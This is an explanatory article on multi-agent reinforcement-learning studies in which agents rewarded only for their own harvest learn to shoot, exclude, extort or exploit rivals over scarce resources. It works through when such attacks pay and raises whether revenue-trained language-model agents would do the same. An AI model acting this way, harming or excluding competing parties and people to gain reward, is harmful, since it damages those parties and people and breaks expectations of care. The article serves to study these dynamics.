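# Resource hoarding and aggression learned by agents in multi-agent reinforcement-learning economies

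## Learning agents, shared resources and social dilemmas

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several computer programs, or agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Engineers use it to train teams of robots and game-playing programs. Other researchers use it to study economic behavior by placing a limited supply of something valuable in a simulated world, rewarding each agent only for what it collects itself, and observing how the agents behave. In some of these experiments, agents have learned to disable their rivals, keep them away from the supply or drive them out of the market. The designers provided the means, such as a beam that temporarily removes a rival from play, but did not program the agents to use them. Explaining why agents learn to do so requires some reinforcement learning and basic game theory.

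### How a single agent learns

At each step, an agent receives an observation of its surroundings, takes an action, and then receives a reward, which is a number. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward over the long run. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues ran the experiments in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) at the AI company DeepMind. Each agent observed a small image of the nearby squares of a grid, and a small neural network chose among eight actions: step in any of four directions, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a beam.

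"Over the long run" needs a precise meaning, because a reward now and a reward much later rarely count the same. The usual total is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, as Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works out, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86. With γ = 0.9 the same reward would count as only 0.21, and with γ = 0 the agent would care about nothing beyond its next reward. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the whole interaction ends at the next step, so that an agent with γ = 0.99 in effect looks about a hundred steps ahead. The discount factor matters a good deal for aggression. Chasing a rival costs time now and pays, if it pays at all, in the apples one gathers later while the rival is gone.

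How does an agent find out that something pays later? Leibo and colleagues used a method called Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the discounted total it will collect if it takes action a in situation s and acts as well as it can from then on. After every step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, max Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action available in s′, and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the correction. For example, if the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the best estimate in the new situation is 3, γ is 0.99 and α is 0.1, then the target value is 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97. The estimate moves a tenth of the way towards it, from 2 to 2.197.

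The term with s′ passes value from later states back to the actions that led to them. In Gathering, the apple-collecting game of Leibo and colleagues, hitting a rival earns no reward. But if the agent collects more apples when the rival is gone, its value estimates for those states rise, and part of that increase passes back to the shot that removed the rival. Over many repetitions, the agent can learn to rate firing as a good action even though firing is never directly rewarded.

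An agent that always took the action it currently rated best might never try the beam, so the designers force it to explore. The common method, epsilon-greedy exploration, makes the agent act at random with probability ε (epsilon) and take its best-rated action the rest of the time. Leibo and colleagues lowered ε from 1.0 to 0.1 during training. At the start, every action was random, so the agent fired the beam about once in eight steps. By the end, the best-rated action had a probability of about 91 per cent, and each of the other seven had a probability of a little over 1 per cent.

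### When the others are learning too

The simplest way to train several agents together is independent learning, in which each agent learns from its own observations, actions and rewards, and treats the other agents as part of its environment. If a rival tends to dodge to the left, an independent learner finds that shots aimed at a certain spot tend to miss, but does not represent this as the rival's habit.

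The rival is also learning. Once it starts dodging to the right, the old estimates are wrong, even though the grid and the rules haven't changed. This makes the environment non-stationary. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) explain in their textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this removes the usual conditions under which Q-learning settles on a best policy. Agents may go in circles as they adapt to one another's changes, and the known proofs that learning will settle down cover only restricted kinds of game. This is a defect for an engineer, but Leibo and colleagues regard it as a feature of the real situations they want to model, because they aim to describe the social effects of a given learning rule rather than how an agent ought to play.

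Independent learning also limits what we can conclude from the results. The agents do not reason about how their own behavior will change what a rival learns. They also cannot talk to each other. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) point out in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* that their agents cannot bargain, seek consensus or appeal to an official, as people who share a fishery can. Any aggression such agents show arises without malice or strategy in the everyday sense.

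In self-play, an agent's rivals are copies of itself. A chess program that trains this way always meets an opponent of its own strength, and learns to exploit its own weaknesses and then remove them. Some authors use the term more loosely, for any training in which all agents run the same learning algorithm. Self-play has good theoretical guarantees in games like chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss and both see the whole board. Murphy warns that outside such games it can cycle without settling and leave policies that are easy to exploit. Real markets don't fit either definition of self-play very well, because their programs come from different developers and may learn by different methods. Albrecht and colleagues call this mixed-play and give trading markets as an example.

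### The social dilemma

Economists call a resource common-pool when it is hard to keep others from using it and each use leaves less for everyone else. Fisheries, pastures and groundwater are standard examples. If twelve agents share an orchard, and picking one more apple today reduces its future growth by three apples, the picker gains one apple and bears a twelfth of the loss, or a quarter of an apple. Each agent therefore gains by picking, whatever the others do, but the group loses every time.

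Game theorists reduce conflicts of this sort to a small table. Two players each choose, once and at the same moment, to cooperate or to defect. There are four payoffs: R, the reward each gets when both cooperate; P, the punishment each gets when both defect; S, the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating with a defector; and T, the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator. The best-known case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version that Leibo and colleagues print, the first number in each cell goes to the row player and the second to the column player:

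| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

So R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 4. A game counts as a social dilemma if its payoffs pass four tests, and this one does:

1. R > P. Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection: 3 > 1.
2. R > S. Mutual cooperation beats being the one who cooperates alone: 3 > 0.
3. 2R > T + S. Steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other: 6 > 4.
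4. T > R, or P > S, or both. Here both hold: 4 > 3 and 1 > 0.

The third test concerns the pair's joint total, and *Altruism and Fair Objective* accordingly lists it as a preference of the group.

*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) uses the field's usual names, greed and fear, for the two halves of the fourth test.

Greed means that T exceeds R, so a player whose partner cooperates can do better by defecting. Fear means that P exceeds S, so defecting is also better when the partner defects. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organizations, uses both words strictly for these differences between payoffs, not for feelings. In the table above, each difference is 1, so defecting earns a player one point more whatever the other player does. If both defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would have received by cooperating.

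Greed and fear can also occur separately. The game of Chicken (R = 3, S = 1, T = 4, P = 0) has greed without fear, since a player who faces a defector does better to give way. The Stag Hunt has fear without greed, since no one gains by deserting a willing partner. In the version Albrecht and colleagues use, two hunters get 4 each if they hunt a stag together. A hunter who goes for a hare gets 3 if the other hunts the stag and 2 if both go for hares, while a lone stag hunter gets nothing. Early in training, when the partner acts more or less at random, hunting the stag brings 2 on average and hunting a hare brings 2.5. Independent learners therefore tend to drift towards the hare, and as each one does, the other's average payoff from hunting the stag falls. Learning can thus lead to a poor outcome for both players even when neither can gain by exploiting a cooperator.

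### From single choices to whole policies

The payoff table is a flawed model of a fight over apples because it treats defection as a single action, and no such action exists in the grid. An agent there takes hundreds of small steps, sees only part of the map, and can respond to what the other agent has begun to do. Whether it is cooperating can be judged only from its pattern of behavior, and is usually a matter of degree.

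Leibo and colleagues therefore moved the dilemma into a Markov game, which has a set of states. Each player has its own partial view of the state, its own actions and its own reward. The current state and all the players' actions together determine the probabilities of the next state. The payoff table is the special case with a single state. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) describes a sequential social dilemma as one in which selfish acts bring immediate benefits while their effects on the group develop over a longer time.

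The formal definition consists of a Markov game, a set of policies that count as cooperation, and a separate set that count as defection. R is now the long-run discounted total that each player receives when both follow cooperative policies, and P, S and T are defined the same way for the other pairings. The game is a sequential social dilemma if these four totals pass the four tests when play starts from at least some states.

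Researchers classify policies by choosing a measurable behaviour and setting two thresholds for it. In Gathering, the behaviour is how often an agent fires its beam. If the thresholds were 1 and 5 shots per 100 steps, a policy that fired less than once per 100 steps would count as cooperative, one that fired more than five times would count as defecting, and one in between would belong to neither set. These labels can mislead because a shot count does not distinguish unprovoked attacks from return fire or misses.

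No one can read the four payoffs off the rules of such a game, so Leibo and colleagues estimate them by simulation:

1. They train agents under different conditions, some of which produce peaceable policies and some aggressive ones.
2. They draw a cooperative and a defecting policy for each of the two players.
3. They match these policies against each other for an episode and enter the rewards in the corresponding cells of the table.
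4. They repeat the draw until the averages settle, and then apply the four tests.

The result, an empirical payoff table, describes the incentives of someone who could choose between finished policies. Learning agents instead have to discover how to cooperate or defect while they are discovering which earns more reward, and one may be much harder to learn than the other. Hitting a moving rival takes aim, whereas picking apples hardly depends on the rival. In Wolfpack, a hunting game from the same paper, cooperation, by contrast, is what requires coordination. Two games with the same kind of payoff table can therefore lead learners to behave differently. This is the main argument Leibo and colleagues give for studying the longer games, and it is a good one, because a table can establish that aggression would earn more reward but not that a given learner will discover it.

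A four-cell payoff table cannot describe a game with more than two players. Perolat and colleagues instead use a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, for their commons game, in which apples regrow more slowly where agents have picked an area nearly bare. The diagram plots the average return of each of two types of policy against the number of other players who follow one of them. *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of test games, restates greed and fear in these terms. Greed is present if a defector earns more than a cooperator when many others cooperate, and fear is present if a defector earns more when few do.

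The 2017 definition is still in use. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) extends it to unequal players, each with its own payoffs R, P, S and T, which is closer to the situation of firms in a market. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses Gathering as one of two standard games for testing policies that large language models generate.

Language models are also why these small worlds are now of practical interest. Companies now use language-model agents, which act through text and software tools, to earn money, and a developer could train such an agent directly on a revenue reward, computed from the money it brings in. Customers would then correspond to the apples, and rival sellers to the other agents on the grid. Agents rewarded only for what they collect themselves have sometimes learned to attack, exclude or monopolize, which raises the question of whether commercial agents trained to earn revenue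 would learn to do the same.

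## Aggression: what agents learned to do when apples grew scarce

In Gathering, Leibo and colleagues put two agents on a small grid with a patch of apples and varied how quickly a picked apple returns and how long an agent stays out of play after its rival shoots it. Agents trained with scarce apples or long removals fired at each other often, and more than agents trained with plentiful apples or short removals. The reward rules were the same in every version, so the difference came from how much reward an agent could gain by attacking.

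### The game and the measurement

An episode of Gathering runs as follows:

1. Each agent sees the squares up to 15 ahead of it and 10 to either side. It appears blue in its own view, and its rival appears red.
2. An agent that steps onto an apple receives a reward of 1. The apple disappears and returns after a set number of steps.
3. An agent can fire a beam in a straight line in the direction it faces. A second hit removes the rival from the game for a set number of steps.
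4. Neither agent gains or loses any reward through a hit.
5. The episode ends after 1,000 steps.

Each agent learned with its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q for each action. The networks had only two hidden layers of 32 units, and training lasted 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes.

Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by dividing the number of times an agent fired by the time both agents were in play. An agent has nobody to shoot at while its rival is away, so including that time would make versions of the game with long removals look more peaceful than they were.

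Beam use rose when apples took longer to return and when removed agents stayed away longer. The differences between versions appeared early in training and mostly lasted. Further training that changed an agent's rate of fire nearly always raised it. The rates appear only in plots, so the direction of each effect is more reliable than its size.

The agents attacked most in the versions of the game with long removal times. The paper calls the removal time "conflict-cost", which could be misread as a deterrent to attacking. The removal hurts only the agent that gets shot. The shooter has all the apples to itself until the other agent returns, and this is its only gain from attacking.

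Leibo and colleagues then matched peaceable policies against aggressive ones to estimate the payoffs. Most of the versions that qualified as social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which both greed and fear are motives for aggression. Greed is a motive because an agent that removes a peaceable rival can take all the apples. Fear is a motive because two aggressive agents tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while an agent that never shoots back gets none. Some of the beam use in the scarce versions may therefore be a response to a rival that fires. The next year, *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) confirmed the dilemma in the same game with policies of many degrees of cooperation, where the original analysis had used only two sets.

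Fighting can lower the rewards of both sides. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) gives payoffs for two agents in Harvest, a related game in which apples stop growing back once agents have picked an area bare. Two agents that did not fire their beams and sometimes waited for regrowth earned about 0.3 each per step, while two that stunned each other and picked everything earned about 0.06 each. Because the second pair both fought and overpicked, it is unclear how much of the fivefold gap comes from the beam.

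### When an attack pays

A simplified example, with numbers that do not come from the experiment, shows why both settings matter. Suppose that apples return at a rate of 0.2 per step and two agents share them equally, so each collects 0.1 per step. One agent stops picking for 10 steps to hunt the other, giving up 10 × 0.1 = 1 apple. If the rival then stays out for 25 steps, the attacker collects an extra 25 × 0.1 = 2.5 apples, for a net gain of 1.5. If the rival stays out for only 5 steps, the attacker collects an extra 0.5 apples, for a net loss of 0.5.

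In general, let k be the number of steps an attack takes, T the number of steps the rival is away, r the rate at which the attacker collects with the rival present, and r′ its rate alone. The attack pays if

T × (r′ − r) > k × r

The left side depends on how much faster an agent collects apples when it is alone. This gain is limited because the agent has to walk to each apple. Suppose that no agent can pick more than 0.2 apples per step. The table shows the result of the same attack, in which an agent hunts for ten steps to get 25 steps alone, at four levels of supply.

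| Apples returning per step | Each agent's rate when sharing | Rate alone | Cost of attack | Gain from attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0 |

In the last row, the apples return as fast as two agents can pick them, so an agent gains nothing by removing its rival. Leibo and colleagues likewise found that when apples were very abundant, even the agents that put the most weight on the future did not learn to attack.

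In the first two rows, halving the supply from 0.2 to 0.1 halves both what the attacker gives up and what it gains, so the gain stays at two and a half times the loss. In this simple model, then, scarcity makes attacks profitable, but once one agent could collect the whole supply by itself, further scarcity doesn't increase the gain relative to the loss. Scarcity probably has another effect in the real game, because when few apples are on the grid, an agent often has nothing to pick and gives up very little by firing while it waits.

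The example also leaves out misses, dodging and return fire, all of which make an attack less worthwhile. But a removal time of 25 steps is realistic for games of this kind, since *Beyond Scalar Rewards* uses that figure in its version of Gathering, where apples also take 25 steps to return.

### Patience, stored experience and network size

The same experiment also varied the agents' discount factor, and agents with a higher one attacked more, as one would expect when an attacker gives up apples first and gains them later. In the example above, with a removal of 25 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, the attacker gives up 0.96 apples in discounted terms and gains 2.01. With a discount factor of 0.9, it gives up 0.65 and gains only 0.32, so it has no reason to learn the attack.

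Agents with more stored experience attacked less. A deep Q-network learns from a store of recent steps, and Leibo and colleagues compared stores of 100,000 and 1,000,000 steps. They argue that a larger store holds more examples of how the rival behaves, and that these help an agent evade the beam more than they help it aim. If rivals dodge well, shooting at them is no longer worthwhile.

Larger networks attacked more, which Leibo and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of aiming at a moving rival. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), DeepMind's summary of the work, adds that the larger networks fired more at every level of scarcity.

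These explanations are plausible, but the measurements are not enough to confirm or rule them out. The beam-use rate counts both hits and misses, so it cannot show whether the larger networks aimed better or only fired more often. Testing this would require the hit rate for each network size.

In Wolfpack, the second game in the paper, two agents, the wolves, chase a third, the prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. The premise is that two wolves can protect the carcass from scavengers better than one can. Cooperation is measured by the average number of wolves present at a capture. This average rose with the size of the bonus for hunting together and with the distance within which a wolf counted as present. The wolves learned two ways to cooperate. Sometimes they met first and then hunted as a pair,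 and sometimes one wolf found the prey and waited for the other before closing in.

The table compares the effects of the three changes to the agents in the two games.

| Change to the agents | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher discount factor | More beam use | More captures by one wolf alone |
| Larger store of experience | Less beam use | Fewer captures by one wolf alone |
| Larger network | More beam use | Fewer captures by one wolf alone |

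Of the three factors, only network size has opposite effects in the two games. Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that a larger network helps agents learn whichever behavior is harder. The harder behavior is attacking in Gathering and hunting together in Wolfpack, where hunting alone is easier because a wolf can ignore its partner.

Agents with more capacity are more likely to learn a behavior that is both rewarded and difficult, whether that behavior is aggression or cooperation. It therefore does not follow from Gathering that smarter agents are more aggressive. "Smarter" is also a generous word for a network with more hidden units, although Leibo and colleagues suggest interpreting network size as cognitive capacity.

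Some recent work on agents that evolve without any reward fits this reading. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) simulated populations that grew to more than 60,000 agents and changed only through mutation and survival. An agent could kill whatever stood in the squares in front of it and then eat what the victim had been carrying. Agents that could see their surroundings evolved better attacks than agents that could not, but also better foraging.

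Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, also finds that the answer depends on conditions, in a setting without weapons. Each agent decides only whether to try for a shared resource of limited capacity, without knowing the limit or the number of other agents. When the resource was scarce, agents that learned by reinforcement overloaded it more often. Whether sophistication helped or harmed depended on the ratio of capacity to population, which a designer can know in advance. Scarcity therefore determined the direction of the effect here too, although the study covers crowding and not attacks.

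### What the word "aggression" covers

A Gathering agent gives firing its beam a high value only because firing in similar situations preceded more apples. It has no separate quantity for the rival's losses, and nothing inside it corresponds to hostility. It would fire just as readily at a gate that blocked its way to the apples, if two hits opened the gate for 25 steps.

The form competition takes also depends on the rules. The beam is the only action directed at the rival, and the agents could not offer to split the grid or warn each other off. If they had been given a fence instead of a beam, they might have competed by claiming territory. The experiment does show that agents will learn to use a harmful tool without any reward for harm itself, provided that harm leads to apples.

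Other researchers measure aggression differently. *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) studies populations of six agents and scores each agent's aggressiveness by the share of the others it dominates. Each population settled firmly into one ranking, but most rankings appeared in only one population. This score describes an agent's position among particular rivals, whereas beam use describes the agent's own actions, so the two numbers aren't comparable. An agent might score high on one and low on the other.

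Press reports in 2017 took "aggression" more literally. Engadget's *DeepMind is using games to test AI aggression and cooperation* is one of the better accounts. It covers Wolfpack, explains that aiming is the harder skill, and notes that the rules of the game matter. But it says the agents start out peacefully and turn on each other as the pile of fruit dwindles, as though they had become angry during a game. In the experiment, the apples kept returning, and the researchers compared agents trained in different versions of the game. Engadget also says the agents became "more hostile" with more computational power, but the researchers had changed the size of a network and counted shots.

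The website OODA Loop repeated a stronger version from ScienceAlert, in which "sabotage, greed, and aggression" appeared only when Google's team tested more complex forms of DeepMind. DeepMind is the company, and its small networks also fired more as apples became scarce. The account leaves out Wolfpack, where larger networks cooperated more, and this omission makes the result look like a general rule that more intelligent agents are more aggressive. The paper also uses the phrase "highly aggressive", but as a label for policies with a high rate of beam use, and it uses "greed" as the name of an inequality between two payoffs.

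### Stronger learners and more varied partners

The 2017 agents were independent learners with tiny networks. Researchers have since built agents that model their rivals or try to influence what their rivals learn, and have tested some of these in games where agents can attack with a beam. If better learning alone led to attacks, these newer agents should attack more than the 2017 agents did.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained agents that take account of their rivals' learning. The method joins many episodes into one long sequence, with the rival updating its policy between episodes. The learning-aware agent observes the whole sequence and maximizes its total reward over it. It can therefore learn to take actions that increase its reward several episodes later by changing what the rival learns, an effect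 that independent learners do not take into account.

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, learning-aware agents learned to extort ordinary learners by steering them into cooperating on unfair terms. When two extortionate agents then trained against each other, both became cooperative. Groups that mixed ordinary and learning-aware agents also reached cooperation, but groups of only learning-aware agents kept defecting against each other. Meulemans and colleagues explain that agents in such a group never observe an ordinary learner changing its behavior, so they don't learn that they can teach another agent to cooperate.

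In the two-player game CleanUp-lite, apples grow in an orchard, but they grow more slowly as a nearby river fills with dirt. Picking an apple earns a reward and cleaning the river earns nothing, so each agent earns more if the other cleans. An agent can also zap the other with a beam, which freezes it for a few steps. Over five runs, ordinary learners zapped less when paired with learning-aware agents, which account for how their partners learn, than when paired with agents trained by earlier methods. Zapping fell further when learning-aware agents trained with both ordinary learners and other learning-aware agents.

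The ordinary learners also ended up cleaning considerably more than their learning-aware partners. They were still better off than ordinary learners paired with agents from the earlier methods, because less fighting and a cleaner river meant more apples. But the learning-aware agents were exploiting them by leaving them most of the unrewarded cleaning, which counting shots would not detect.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that much of this machinery is unnecessary if the partners are varied enough. Their agents played a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played half its episodes against another learner and half against a simple fixed strategy drawn at random. It was not told which opponent it faced and had to work this out from the moves. In ten runs with different random seeds, agents trained this way learned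 to cooperate. When the researchers removed the fixed strategies, or told the agent at the start whom it was playing, the agents ended up in mutual defection.

An agent that must identify its opponent learns to adapt during the episode, which leaves it open to extortion. Each learner starts to extort the other, and the mutual pressure moves both towards cooperation. Weis and colleagues tested these steps one at a time, which makes their explanation stronger than most in this field. They showed that self-interested learners can escape mutual defection, but their game has only two actions and no beam for putting a rival out of play, so they did not test what learners would do if they had one.

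For that, the most direct numbers come from Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*. Their agent learns to predict how its partner will respond to each action it might take. It then estimates how well the partner would do, by applying its own Q function with the roles swapped, and adds this to the value of the action:

Q_C = Q(own action, partner's action) + α × Q(partner's predicted action, own action)

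Here the first entry is always the action of the player whose return is being estimated, and α sets the weight of the partner's return. The agent also learns a punishing policy, which subtracts the second term that the cooperative policy adds. A switching version of the agent starts by cooperating, keeps a running total of how far the partner's behavior falls short of a cooperator's expected behavior, and punishes for a fixed number of steps once the total passes a threshold.

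The researchers ran these agents in CleanUp-lite on a four-by-five grid, where a zap removes the target from the game for five rounds. Each agent's partner was either a copy of itself or a learner using PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning method. The table gives the new agent's total zaps during training, averaged over five runs.

| Agent and partner | Attempted zaps | Successful zaps |
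|---|---|---|
| Cooperative agent with a copy of itself | 11,000 | 3,300 |
| Cooperative agent with a PPO learner | 31,000 | 6,000 |
| Switching agent with a PPO learner | 60,000 | 12,000 |

The same cooperative method produced almost three times as many attempted zaps when the partner learned differently. The exact ratios are unreliable because the runs varied widely, by 18,000 either way in the second row and 29,000 in the third. Still, results from self-play may understate how much agents will fight with partners from another developer. Morri and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about pairing different algorithms.

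The rise in the third row has another cause. Subtracting the partner's estimated return directly rewards the agent for harming its partner, which nothing in Gathering did. The designers chose this to deter selfish partners, so the attacks are partly their choice. The threat worked very well in the simple matrix games. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a switching agent and a PPO learner earned a combined 5.99 out of a possible 6, while two PPO learners earned 2. The benefit was doubtful in CleanUp-lite, where the combined return was 14 for two PPO learners, 16 with the switching agent and 18 with the agent that only cooperated, and the ranges overlap.

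Punishment should do poorly in CleanUp-lite because a frozen partner cannot clean, so each successful zap reduces the shooter's future supply of apples. In Gathering, the rival contributes nothing, so removing it only benefits the shooter. An agent that fires less in CleanUp-lite may just have learned that its partner is useful, which makes its behavior limited evidence about Gathering. None of these three groups tested their agents in Gathering with scarce apples and long removals, the conditions that most favor attacking.

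Commons Harvest, the game in which overpicked apples stop growing back, is closer in this respect because a rival there is mostly a competitor. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested another method for influencing a rival's learning in a seven-player version, with five copies of the new agent and two exploiters. The new agents averaged a normalized return of 1.63, well above that of plain PPO agents. This is good evidence that the group coped with the exploiters, but it does not show whether they did so by holding fire or by harvesting more carefully.

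Changing what agents are rewarded for can matter more than changing how well they learn. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained seven agents in Commons Harvest, each with PPO for 5 million steps. The agents could fire a beam that took 1 from the shooter's reward and 50 from the target's. The beam does not remove anyone, so it frees no apples directly. Some of the agents also had a penalty for earning either less or more than the others, which researchers usually add to make agents cooperate.

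Inequality aversion gave agents in this game a motive to shoot. An agent that trails a rival by 60 points can hit it once, losing 1 point while the rival loses 50, and cut the gap to 11. When inequality-averse agents had full knowledge of one another's rewards, they harvested almost nothing or fired at one another, and their collective return averaged −1,935 per episode over eight runs. Since each hit removes 51 points in total, that is equivalent to about 38 hits per episode with no apples collected. Another set of agents, which estimated the others' rewards and had a weaker penalty for falling behind, had little reason to fire and kept harvesting.

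## Exclusion: keeping others away from a shared resource

Exclusion means keeping others away from a resource, whether or not the excluder uses it up or stores it. An agent can do this through aggression, for example by shooting every rival that comes near its apples, but a wall could also keep rivals out without harming them. Much aggression excludes no one, since a shot at a passing rival may only slow it down. Exclusion also differs from hoarding, which means holding more than one uses. An agent that guards a patch and eats each apple as it appears excludes others without hoarding.

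A fishery is a common-pool resource partly because nobody can keep others out. If one party can exclude the others, that party becomes the owner and the fishery becomes a private good. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies this distinction to apple-picking games. Perolat and colleagues tested whether learning agents would turn a common-pool resource into a private good on their own.

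### The commons game

Their commons game, which later papers call Harvest or Commons Harvest, puts twelve agents in an orchard for episodes of 1,000 steps. The learning method, reward and beam are similar to those in Gathering, but here a single hit ("tagging") removes the target from play for 25 steps.

In Gathering, a picked apple always comes back, but here the chance that it does depends on how many apples remain within two squares of the empty spot.

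| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait if nothing else changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps |

When agents pick a patch down from five apples to two, it regrows about ten times more slowly. If they take the last two, nothing grows there again until the next episode.

An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest nearly optimally, leaving enough apples for regrowth. It had the same selfish reward as the agents in the group experiments, but it bore the whole loss from overpicking. With twelve agents, most of that loss falls on the other eleven.

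### Four measures of a group

One agent's reward says little about how the group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues defined four measures, which researchers still use. For N agents, an episode of T steps and a total reward Rᵢ for agent i, they are:

- Efficiency, U = ΣRᵢ / T, the group's total reward per step. If the agents pick 600 apples in 1,000 steps, U is 0.6.
- Equality, E = 1 − ΣᵢΣⱼ|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2NΣRᵢ), which is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. It equals 1 if all agents earn the same. If one of twelve takes everything, it is 1/12, or about 0.08.
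- Sustainability, S, the average step at which agents collect their rewards. Steady picking through all 1,000 steps gives about 500, while steady picking that empties the map by step 500 gives about 250.
- Peace, P = (NT − steps spent out of play) / T, the average number of agents in play. With twelve agents, 160 hits would cost 160 × 25 = 4,000 agent-steps and bring peace down from 12 to 8.

Peace is based on the time agents spend out of play, whereas the measure of aggression in Gathering counted shots. Missed shots don't lower peace, and neither do threats that keep rivals away, so peace can be high on a map where exclusion is complete.

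### Collapse and recovery

At the start of training, the agents wandered at random and ate any apples they found. The orchard stayed healthy throughout each episode, and efficiency was close to its peak. Over roughly 900 episodes, the agents learned to head for dense patches and not to fire the beam, since hitting another agent gained them nothing when apples were plentiful. Peace rose as a result.

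Every agent then became so good at picking apples that, at the worst point, they had stripped the map by about step 500. Sustainability dropped sharply, and the group collected less than half as many apples as it had when moving at random.

Recovery began at about episode 1,500. The agents learned that when apples were very scarce, tagging a rival saved apples that the rival would have taken. They then began to tag each other when apples were less and less scarce. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose back to slightly above their starting levels.

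Yield could rise while peace fell because agents that are out of play cannot pick apples. If peace is 8, only eight of the twelve agents are harvesting at a typical moment, so more apples stay on the map to support regrowth. Perolat and colleagues checked this with a second run without the tagging beam. Sustainability ended considerably lower, and the agents often emptied the orchard before the episode ended. The beam was the only difference between the runs, which is good evidence that the recovery depended on tagging.

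It is hard to judge these agents by how little they fight, because their attacks saved the resource and a ban on tagging would have left the orchard emptier. But the recovery was modest. After thousands of episodes of learning, the group did only slightly better than when its agents acted at random.

Later work suggests that the recovery is also fragile. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, reproduced both the collapse and the recovery with deep Q-networks. When they switched to PPO, the more common method today, the agents overharvested and never recovered under any of the training settings tested. The researchers suggest that PPO learns only from what its current policies do, so once every agent is greedy, its data no longer contain examples of anything better. A deep Q-network also learns from stored older experience.

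The learning method can't be the whole explanation, though, because other groups have used deep Q-networks and seen no recovery. In *Fairness over Equality*, ten agents, some earning 0.5 per apple and the others 1.5, ended up in mutual defection. Peace fell as the agents fought more, and the orchard still collapsed. Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, also trained ten agents, rewarding each only for its own apples. The average return peaked at about 67 apples per agent and then fell to about 50, while sustainability fell from about 480 to 260, which is roughly the change from steady picking to a map that is bare by the middle of the episode.

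Wu and Silva then added each agent's reputation to its reward. Agents formed a bad opinion of any agent they saw eating one of the last two apples in view or tagging an agent in good standing, and a good opinion of any agent that stood next to such an apple and left it. Returns rose above 110 apples per agent, and agents tagged each other less. Restraint therefore offered a large gain in their version of the game, but agents rewarded only for their own apples did not find it. The added reward was strong, however. At every step, a perfect reputation was worth as much as an apple, far more than the agents earned by picking.

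Exclusion also persisted under this system. When all agents shared their opinions with the whole population, yield was highest but equality fell. The beam hit agents with bad reputations more consistently, and Wu and Silva suspect that repeated time-outs left these agents little chance to repair their reputations.

### Who gains from tagging

Perolat and colleagues drew a Schelling diagram to separate what benefits an individual from what benefits the group. It has one curve for taggers, one for non-taggers, and a third for the average return of the whole group.

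After 3,000 episodes of training, tagging was a dominant strategy: an agent earned a higher return by tagging, however many of the others tagged. If every agent follows this incentive, all twelve tag. But the group's average return was highest with five taggers and seven non-taggers, so some tagging helped the group, but the incentives lead to too much of it.

The diagram also shows that after 500 episodes of training, each agent that switched from tagging to not tagging lowered everyone else's return. By 3,000 episodes, in groups with more than five non-taggers, another switch instead raised the returns of the remaining taggers and lowered those of the other non-taggers. This is probably because the taggers had one fewer competitor that could tag them, while the non-taggers had to share what was left with one more harvester.

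So the attacks that save the orchard do not benefit all agents equally. The average return can recover while rewards shift from agents that do not tag to agents that do, and the average alone does not show that shift.

### Territories and first movers

General fighting lowers the number of harvesters but gives no agent its own territory. To test whether an agent would learn to hold territory, Perolat and colleagues let only one of the twelve agents use the beam. In repeated runs, this agent learned to control one part of the map by tagging agents that entered it. It moved over a smaller area than the others and collected more apples. It generally kept the apple stock in its territory healthy, while the other eleven agents depleted the rest, which was most of the map.

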